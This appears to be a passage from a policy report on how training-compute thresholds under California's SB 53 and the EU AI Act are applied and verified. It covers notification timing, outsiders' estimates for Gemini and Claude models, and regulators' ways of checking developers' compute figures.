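The developer could also treat the model as covered. This is probably the better choice for most developers, because the main duty for an individual model is light. California's required transparency report mostly contains basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages, which the developer can put in a model card it was going to publish anyway. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, but if it has other models above the threshold, it already has a framework for making those assessments.

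The decision is harder for a company that has never trained a frontier model, because the total determines whether it becomes a frontier developer, with duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer with high enough revenue must also publish a framework. The company therefore has more reason to calculate the total carefully. It can also follow some of the rules voluntarily, since the law encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

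Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that fails to publish a required report, and an honest miscount of operations may not be a defense. The law's good-faith exception applies to false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework. It doesn't mention a developer that publishes no report because it miscounted.

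California could remove some of this uncertainty. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists which companies the policy should cover among the state's early implementation choices. Stating a counting method and margin of error would help companies near the threshold more than slightly changing the threshold would.

### When the European duty to notify begins

At 40% utilization, the 60-day run adds about 1.3 × 10^24 operations a day and passes 10^25 on its eighth day. Two weeks later, on day 22, the total is 2.8 × 10^25. A developer that read only the first half of the rule might think its deadline is day 22.

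The notification deadline can fall before the model meets the threshold. Article 52(1) requires developers to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission reasons that developers plan large runs and allocate chips in advance, so they should estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. If that estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks start when they make it.

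If the developer completes its estimate three weeks before training, it has to notify the Commission at least a week before training starts. If it completes the estimate only five days before training, the notification deadline falls nine days into the run, when the total is already 1.2 × 10^25.

The provider can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk, but there is no model to test yet. The Commission instead accepts forecasts of benchmark results, for example those based on smaller models trained with the same methods. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model's design with existing models.

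### Six points at which a developer learns more

"Becomes known" is vague, because a developer's knowledge of a run builds up over months. Erben and colleagues divide the process into six points and list what a regulator would gain or lose by requiring notification at each one:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
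| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still very uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources to pretraining | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
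| 5. Start of training | First day | First measurements of actual compute use | Developer has already committed its resources |
| 6. End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute total | Too late for preventive action |

They choose the fourth point. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but hasn't used most of the compute. It can tell the regulator how many chips of which type it will use in each stage, the expected utilization and number format, and the shortest and longest likely duration. For the invented run, that information would be enough to repeat the whole calculation.

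Their timing for this point is inconsistent. The table gives a few days to two weeks before training. In the report's summary, they put sufficient certainty at one to three weeks before training and say that developers typically finalize their compute allocation three to four weeks before. They acknowledge having little public information about how companies plan their runs, so none of these figures should be treated as a rule.

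The fourth point also seems late for a run this far above the threshold. Once the developer has reserved 16,384 Ironwood chips for 60 days, it hardly needs to know the utilization, because even 10% would bring the total to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, notification may be required when a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, which could happen at the first or second point. But companies change or cancel plans, and a regulator might not want notifications about models that are never trained. The fourth point suits a run close to the threshold better, because the developer needs the results of its scaling experiments to know which side it will be on.

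None of the six points fits a model that crosses the threshold through later training. The seven-day run ends at 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning that used 30% as much compute would raise the total to 1.19 × 10^25. If the developer decides to add it a month after pretraining, the two weeks should begin when it makes that decision, or when it can first foresee the result. Erben and colleagues propose a similar rule for large-scale training after pretraining, based on when the developer is reasonably certain that the combined total will exceed the threshold. For models that a company updates continuously, they suggest using the date when it commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

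A provider should keep a dated record of its estimates, because it may have to show when it knew that a run would cross the threshold. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

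### What a developer "intends to use" in California

SB 53 also counts future compute, but once training has started, its test for a frontier developer is how much compute the company intends to use, rather than how much it knows it will use.

If the developer in the example plans only the 60-day run, it intends to use 7.8 × 10^25 operations and isn't covered. If it plans from the start to include the reinforcement learning, it intends to use 1.02 × 10^26 and becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, when it has performed about 1% of those operations. The statute has no rule for a developer that will add reinforcement learning only if the base model turns out well, or one whose plan gives a range such as 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26.

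A company that becomes a frontier developer doesn't have to notify anyone that the run has started. Its transparency report is due when it deploys the model, so for that duty it can use records from the finished run instead of a forecast. If the company releases the base model at 7.8 × 10^25 operations and adds the reinforcement learning later, the first release needs no transparency report, but the updated model does. In Europe, the company would have had to notify the Commission long before either release.

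## What outsiders can estimate about Google's and Anthropic's models

The public rarely learns how much compute was used to train a model. In Europe, developers notify the Commission, and California doesn't ask for a figure. Developers usually keep the number secret for competitive reasons, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in the December 2026 statement reported by IT之家. Researchers and analysts therefore make their own estimates, and much of the debate over which models the laws cover relies on them.

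### Three ways to estimate an undisclosed run

Epoch AI estimates training compute from the chips, from the model and its data, or from benchmark scores.

OpenAI's iGPT-L, an image model described in 2020, is a good example of the chip method. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and estimated a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% utilization typical for large runs, so a wrong guess within that range changes the total by a factor of 1.7 at most. The errors get much larger when the developer hasn't published the number of chips or the length of the run.

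If outsiders know or can guess the model's size and the amount of training data, they can use the architecture-based formula instead. Errors in the two guesses multiply, so guessing twice the true number of active parameters and twice the true number of tokens produces an estimate four times the true compute.

Benchmark scores are useful for estimating a model's training compute when little else is known. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable, and Epoch AI checks the method by leaving out some scores and seeing whether the results still make sense. It also considers what it knows about the developer's hardware.

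This method assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into capability about as efficiently as the models used for comparison. If its developer has better techniques, the model scores higher than its compute would predict, and the estimate comes out too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing similar models. For leading language models from 2024, it used for comparison only models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so.

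Reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. Their pretraining loss was nearly identical, but an outsider who saw only the scores could easily conclude that Anthropic had used much more pretraining compute for Sonnet 3.7.

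*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models on a single capability scale, so researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how capability grows with compute, so an outsider who wants to estimate compute from capability still has to supply that relationship.

### What Epoch AI's confidence labels mean

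Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval. The table shows these intervals for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Margin | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

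Even a "Confident" estimate of this size isn't precise enough to show whether a model is above the Californian threshold. The range for a "Speculative" estimate runs from well below the European threshold to well above the Californian one.

The confidence label depends more on what information is missing than on Epoch AI's method. If only the utilization is unknown, the estimate should still be "Confident". If the number format is also unclear, it may drop to "Likely". Epoch AI had to work out GPT-4's hardware and training time from secondhand reports, so it gives that estimate as an example of "Speculative".

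Each entry has a single confidence label for compute, parameters and data, based on whichever is least certain. A model can therefore have a low-confidence label because its parameter count is a guess, even if its compute is fairly well known.

Epoch AI's totals also differ from the legal ones. Epoch AI records pretraining compute, including that of any base models the developer reused, and puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. SB 53 counts both, so a model listed at 9 × 10^25 in the main column may be over California's threshold.

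### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. It disclosed that it trained the model on TPU v4 chips, using pods of 4,096 chips in several data centers, but not how many pods it used or for how long.

Epoch AI used outside reports to estimate how many chips Google used to train Gemini Ultra. SemiAnalysis had suggested that Google could have used 14 pods, or about 57,000 chips. The news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 chips for the Gemini project, though it may not have used all of them for Ultra. At 40% utilization, 57,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, and 77,000 would perform 2.2 × 10^25.

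The length of the training run made a bigger difference. Epoch AI's notes gave it as three to six months, but the code for the calculation used one to six months. The code produced a hardware-based estimate of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which rises to about 10^26 FLOP using the range in the notes.

Epoch AI also assumed a utilization of 40% to 60%, which is probably too high for an average over the whole run. Google's PaLM, trained on the same type of chip, reached 46% while training was running, but only about 30% when downtime and repeated work are included.

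The table shows the effect of these assumptions. It uses 66,000 chips, about midway between the two reports' figures, and the geometric mean of the low and high ends of each range.

| Length of run | Utilization | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months (middle of 1–6) | 49% | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 4.2 months (middle of 3–6) | 49% | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 4.2 months | 30% | 5.9 × 10^25 |

Correcting only the duration nearly doubles the estimate, but also lowering the utilization brings it almost back to the original figure. That figure may therefore have been about right because two errors canceled out.

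Epoch AI estimated the model's training compute from the hardware evidence and benchmark scores, and noted that the evidence was limited. It reportedly published a figure of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2024 and later lowered it to 5 × 10^25. SemiAnalysis plotted the model at 7 × 10^25 in June 2024, which its 57,000 chips would reach in a little over four months at 40% utilization.

All these estimates are at least five times the European threshold, so the disagreement would matter only for California's. A model with a true total of 9 × 10^25 would exceed California's threshold after a modest amount of reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

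### Gemini models from 2025 and 2026

Google has disclosed some of the inputs for its newer models. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several complete TPU v5p pods, each with 8,960 chips. If "several" means three, and all three worked on one model at 40% of their BF16 peak, they would reach 10^25 FLOP after 23 days and 10^26 after 234 days. Eight pods would reach 10^26 after 88 days.

A Gemini 2.5 model trained this way is therefore very likely above the European threshold, but could be above or below the Californian one. The smaller models in the Gemini 2.5 family may have needed far less compute.

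European law requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, which gives outsiders one more clue about Gemini 3. A Korean-language article, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), describes Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google chose the highest band on the form for each type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

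The text band sets a lower limit of 10 trillion tokens on D in the architecture-based formula, assuming the model trained on all of the text at least once. A model with 100 billion active parameters would then have used at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the text. But the band has no upper limit. At 10 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.7 trillion active parameters to reach 10^26 FLOP, while at 40 trillion tokens it would need only about 420 billion. Images, audio and video add more tokens. The summary also gives only the size of the data, not how many times the model trained on it.

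Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, but an estimate of its training compute depends heavily on the TPU generation, since an Ironwood chip has five times the peak BF16 throughput of a v5p. Without knowing the generation, the number of chips, the length of the run or the number of active parameters, an outsider's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro would be "Speculative" on Epoch AI's scale.

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, so it had not put any earlier Gemini model above that level. This is only weak evidence that those Gemini models were all below it, because Epoch AI's database has no compute figure for some notable models.

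### Why chip shipments don't reveal a single run

Outsiders know more about how many chips Google gets than about how it uses them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page summarizes a November 2026 estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The estimated computing power of these shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful.

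At 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about a day. Over 90 days they could perform 9 × 10^27, more than 90 times California's threshold. The shipments therefore show that Google has enough hardware for a run above the threshold, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a particular model's training exceeded it.

Google's own researchers don't get all of these chips either, because Google also supplies customers such as Anthropic and needs chips to run Gemini for its users. A chip that Broadcom ships in September may not be running in a data center until months later.

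Estimates of who *uses* the chips are more relevant, but still too broad. Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.58 million H100 equivalents. A 90-day run at 30% utilization would pass 10^26 operations with only 1.4% of that capacity. To detect such a run, an outsider would have to know how Google divided the rest to within about a percentage point, and the capacity estimate is much less precise than that.

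Adding up the world's chips is even less helpful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, although it expects their share to grow.

Spending data have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At 2024 prices, a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million, less than 1% of that amount.

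Capacity figures are much more useful for ruling companies out. A developer with access to only 2,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days under the same assumptions. Its model would be below the European threshold unless it trained for longer, used the chips unusually well or got some of its compute elsewhere.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. McCandlish made the same points, and both credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress.

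backslashN reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is fairly easy to compare with SB 53's threshold. If the figure had covered only pretraining, a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining could have been consistent with the statement and still exceeded the threshold once later training was counted.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and possibly Opus 5.0 as well. Anthropic has not confirmed which models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

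Nesov had earlier guessed that the initial training of Opus 4.x took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and revised the guess after the statement:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Compute from 6 · P · D | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

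The new total is about a quarter of the old one. In hardware terms, the new estimate assumes half as many chips and switches to BF16, in which an H100 is half as fast. At 40% utilization, either version of the run would take a little under three months. Anthropic also trains on Trainium and TPUs, so the actual chips may have been quite different, and "H100s" here is only a unit of computing power.

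In making the earlier guess, Nesov also tried to match the model's size to Anthropic's profit margin on running its models, since a larger model costs more to run. But that calculation depends on how efficiently the chips generate text, which outsiders don't know either. Nesov had assumed 60% to 70% of what the hardware allows and now thinks about 40% is more likely. Lower efficiency makes each token more expensive, so a smaller model can be consistent with the same margin.

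If the statement does cover these Opus models, the earlier guess was at least three times too high. Epoch AI allows about that much error even in its best category of estimates, so the miss isn't surprising for a model whose developer had published so little. The revised guess doesn't confirm Anthropic's statement, because Nesov chose the new inputs to fit it.

Better algorithms may keep pushing outside estimates in the same direction. Nesov thinks that with methods that became available in 2026, a developer can reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. An outsider who compares a model trained with those methods to older models could then overestimate its compute by a factor of three, even with accurate benchmark scores. (Compute itself may still grow quickly. For the large run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027, Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an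 earlier guess of 6 × 10^27.)

According to McCandlish, Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, based on its own numbers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two thresholds.

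The lower threshold would also be easier for outsiders to apply to the most capable models. Nesov's two guesses for Opus 4.x are on opposite sides of 10^26, but both are far above 10^25. The difficult cases would then be smaller models, whose compute fewer people try to estimate.

### Which models does SB 53 cover?

Commentators disagree about whether any model has reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current foundation model has, and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Months before the law passed, however, Epoch AI had estimated that Grok-3 was above 10^26. It also projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

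Brookings is clearly wrong about the distance to the threshold. Meta's published figures put Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of only 2.5 below the threshold. Several orders of magnitude would mean a factor of at least a hundred.

Brookings's claim also conflicts with its own statement that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If no such model existed or was in training, the law would have no frontier developers to cover. Brookings seems to treat revenue above $500 million as a separate way to qualify, but the statute applies the revenue test only to companies that are already frontier developers.

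Recent models make "none" even harder to defend. *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or almost 10^27, for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is plausible, since 100,000 GB200s using 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization would perform 9 × 10^26 operations in about 70 days. Even if the figure is five times too high, the model is above the threshold.

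Epoch AI's projection is probably too high for some developers. It assumed that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but Anthropic's statement suggests that at least one leading developer has needed less compute than outsiders expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes a similar forecast for the European threshold, projecting 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028.

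These projections count models differently than California does. Epoch AI counts each new base run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, count as one model. Under SB 53, a developer may need a new transparency report for a substantially modified version. Epoch AI also includes only models it considers notable. If its compute estimates are right, its 30 models could therefore correspond to many more releases under the law.

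People also disagree about whether the compute threshold has already excluded incidents from regulation. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's "reporting threshold". The state may not have meant the compute threshold, since the law also limits which kinds of harm developers must report.

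When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a model is covered, how complicated that determination is, and whether a company can make it before training starts. A compute threshold does fairly well on the last criterion because developers plan their training runs. It does poorly on outside verification, at least for models trained with close to 10^26 operations whose developers publish neither model size nor chip-hours.

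California may also make a model's total training compute matter less. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If legislators apply those standards to every developer, a company would have to meet them whether training its model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

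## What only the developer knows and what a regulator can check

Regulators can ask developers for their records instead of relying on outside estimates like those in the previous section. How well they can check those records depends on who else has the same information, and when a developer trains a model on its own chips, there may be no one else who does.

### Who holds which records

The table shows who would normally have the records behind a hardware-based or architecture-based estimate in three cases.

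| Record | Developer renting from a separate cloud company | Anthropic renting TPUs from Google | Google training on its own TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type and chip-hours | Developer and cloud company | Anthropic and Google | Google |
| Peak speed | Chip maker; customers can test it | Google; Anthropic can test it | Google; customers can test chips it rents out or sells |
| Power draw and network traffic | Cloud company, partly the developer | Google, partly Anthropic | Google |
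| Number format and utilization logs | Developer | Anthropic | Google |
| Active parameters and training tokens | Developer | Anthropic | Google |
| Rollouts generated and used | Developer | Anthropic | Google |

Cloud companies already collect their share of these records for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware-based ways to monitor AI computing, verify claims about it or enforce rules on it. The records can confirm how many chips were used and for how long, but they set only an upper limit on the number of operations.

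For example, a cloud company's records for the 60-day run in the worked example would show 16,384 Ironwood chips and 23.6 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed 2.0 × 10^26 operations in BF16 or 3.9 × 10^26 in FP8. The total of 7.8 × 10^25 operations also depends on utilization, which the cloud company doesn't know.

Software can help identify what a customer's chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy under cooperative conditions, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Such classifiers would help a regulator find large training runs, but they wouldn't determine how much compute counts toward a legal threshold, because that also depends on whether text was generated for training (a rollout) or for an evaluation.

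Anthropic's case is more complicated than the table shows because the company rents from several suppliers. Ansari points out that one cloud company's records don't cover work done elsewhere, so checking a model trained on both Trainium and TPUs would require records from at least two companies. If Anthropic buys some of its TPUs and runs them itself, no cloud company will have billing records for those chips.

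When Google trains Gemini, it is both the cloud company and the developer. It may have excellent internal records, but no independent company has a second set. Erben and colleagues acknowledge in their study for the European Commission's research service that cloud records may be less valuable when the cloud company and the developer are closely integrated or are one company.

European regulators would also have trouble getting cloud records in the other two cases. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for usage data to prove compliance. Google is its own cloud company, so its data would not be independent proof.

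### What the EU can demand

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, whether or not training took more than 10^25 operations. The documentation must include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can request this documentation at any time.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to help show compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form for recording training compute. The Commission automatically receives the total only when a provider notifies it of a model with systemic risk, not when the provider completes the form.

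Erben and colleagues recommend that the notification contain enough evidence for the regulator to check the estimate. They would include the chips, utilization, number format, results from scaling experiments and expected rate of hardware failures. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of suitable documentation, though it lacks full details of the training data and the timeline. Meta published that paper, so at least one large developer was willing to make much of this information public.

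Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had four main powers to enforce the rules. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article. The last column shows how they could be used to check a compute total.

| Article | Power | Use in checking a total |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Get the estimate, its inputs and the logs behind them |
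| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Compare its performance with its declared compute |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Make a provider meet duties it wrongly thought didn't apply |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punish false answers as well as missed duties |

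Article 91 is the most useful for a compute total. Access to a model under Article 92 might also reveal its number of active parameters, if the access goes beyond what ordinary customers get. It wouldn't reveal how many tokens the model trained on or how many rollouts the developer discarded.

The fines matter even when the Commission can't verify an answer. Cornelißen writes that they also apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request and to refusing access to a model. A company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with annual turnover of €100 billion is €3 billion, so it has good reason to check a figure before sending it.

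An employee who knows that a declared total is wrong can also report it. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool, according to Mätzler. The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations. When one company designs the chips, owns the data center and trains the model, its employees may be the only independent source with access to both the chip logs and the model's details.

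### What California can demand

California gets much less information, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to include a training compute total in any of the documents it mandates. Developers may also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. To show that a developer should have published a transparency report for a model, the state might have to prove that training took more than 10^26 operations. It could presumably demand the records in an investigation or lawsuit, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the developer's total was wrong.

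A whistleblower could provide that reason, but SB 53's own protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the chip logs may not fit that description. California's general whistleblower law may still protect an engineer who reports a suspected violation to the authorities.

### What the authorities have done so far

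The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers in late August 2026, according to Cornelißen. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Most requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not disclose whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties. The AI Office must therefore have had some basis to decide which providers belong in that group, whether their notifications or its own assessment.

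*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit using the new powers has 36 staff. That is about one person for each provider that received a request, and the unit also has to evaluate models. It can't reconstruct every provider's training runs from raw logs, so it will have to choose a few cases or rely on summaries, even though the new powers make Brussels the world's top AI regulator according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

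Some politicians want the office to be more active. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

No authority seems to have publicly confirmed or corrected a developer's compute total. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. Cornelißen's timeline of the first six weeks of enforcement includes no such list, no published compute figure and no dispute over a total. The timeline may be incomplete, and the Commission may have published something since. In September, the Commission declined to comment even on which model versions were available in the EU.

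California has no totals to publish, and the answers to the 2024 federal survey are confidential.

Developers can't yet learn from a decided case how a regulator treats a doubtful input. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

### Comparing the two formulas

The easiest check is for the regulator to ask the developer for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate. Erben and colleagues call this highly feasible because the Commission already has the power to request the inputs. Comparing the two estimates can reveal a missing training stage, a wrong chip count or a peak speed for the wrong number format, provided the mistake affects only one of them.

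The proposed tenfold gap is reasonable grounds for accusing a developer of non-compliance, but many serious mistakes are smaller. Using Trainium3's sparse BF16 peak (a factor of 3.75) or counting each Ironwood chip as two devices (a factor of two) could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

A lower trigger would be better for asking questions. A regulator could ask for an explanation whenever the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two or fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

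The comparison is less informative when a developer operates its own chips, since the same company supplies both sets of inputs. Erben and colleagues concede that the method can't detect fraudulent reporting, because a regulator can only compare the declared figures with each other. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware.

The regulator should also check that the developer didn't calculate utilization from the model's parameters and tokens, because that would make the two estimates agree automatically. Step times, checkpoint dates and logs of failed machines are more useful because they have to be consistent with each other over months of training.

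### Energy records

Electricity use offers a partly independent check because the power company also measures it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy consumption to infer how many hours the chips ran, then calculate their own total for training compute.

Suppose the 60-day run used 23.6 million kilowatt-hours. If each chip drew an average of 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the regulator would calculate 23.6 million chip-hours, which matches the developer's records. If the developer had declared only half as many chip-hours, each chip would have had to draw an average of 2 kilowatts, and the regulator could ask the developer to explain the higher figure.

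The result can be no more accurate than the power figure. If the regulator knows only that each chip drew between 0.8 and 1.2 kilowatts, it gets between 19.7 and 29.5 million chip-hours. It also needs the utilization, and if it knows only that this was between 30% and 50%, the total could be anywhere from 4.9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That whole range is above the European threshold, but the total could be above or below the Californian one.

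Custom chips add to this problem because their designers don't always publish how much power they draw. Amazon, for example, hasn't published the figure for Trainium2. The regulator would have to get it from the company it is checking or measure it in a data center.

An electricity meter at the site boundary records only the total electricity used there. Google trains models, runs Gemini for customers and rents out TPUs, and the meter doesn't separate these uses. Ansari writes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the rate at which other computing would be mistaken for training.

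Energy data are better for measuring a company's overall capacity. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* converts the total power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for its data centers into H100 equivalents, but describes the situation at Google DeepMind as less clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says the group combines developers' power disclosures, where available, with financial filings and analysts' estimates.

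The energy figure in a provider's technical documentation may not be an independent check on its chip-hours, because the AI Act allows the provider to estimate its energy use. If the provider calculated that estimate from its chip-hours, converting it back will return the number the provider started with.

### Chip deliveries

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Broadcom also knows how many Google received. Erben and colleagues propose that chip vendors disclose large transactions, which would help regulators identify who owns large clusters.

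Delivery records can contradict a declaration. A company can't have trained on 16,384 Ironwood chips if it had received only 10,000 by the end of the run. Delivery dates can also help identify the chip. If no Ironwood chips had arrived when training started, the developer must have begun on an older TPU, and the regulator should use that chip's lower peak speed.

Chip shipments are little help in estimating one model's training compute at a company as large as Google, where the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. They are more useful for ruling out small developers that own too few chips to reach a threshold and don't rent any.

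The EU can't easily get these records either. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission question model providers, and Erben and colleagues note that most chip vendors are outside the EU. Google could supply its purchase records itself, and the Commission could compare them with Broadcom's accounts.

### Working back from performance

A regulator could also infer a model's compute from its performance, as outsiders do with benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest using this for spot checks of models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold. This method needs no chip records, so it works the same way for a Gemini model trained on TPUs and a model trained on rented Nvidia chips.

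The method estimates compute by reversing a scaling law. Because prediction error falls slowly as compute rises, a small mistake in measuring that error greatly changes the estimate. If ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11%, a 1% mistake in measuring the error changes the compute estimate by about 22%, and a 3% mistake changes it by about 80%.

More efficient algorithms cause a larger problem, because estimating a model's compute by comparing its performance with that of older models then gives too high a figure. If developers now need only a third as much compute for the same performance, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would seem to have used 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how efficient the developer's methods are, which is one of the things developers most want to keep secret.

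The test can also underestimate compute. A run with poor data or badly chosen settings may use more than 10^25 operations and produce a mediocre model, which the test would place below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning and distillation weaken the comparison further, so even a careful estimate could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The test is a good way to choose which models to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

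### The argument over secrecy

Developers keep training details secret mainly because of competition. A rival that learned the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the share of compute used for reinforcement learning would know a lot about how to build a similar model. Utilization logs could also reveal how well a company uses its own chips.

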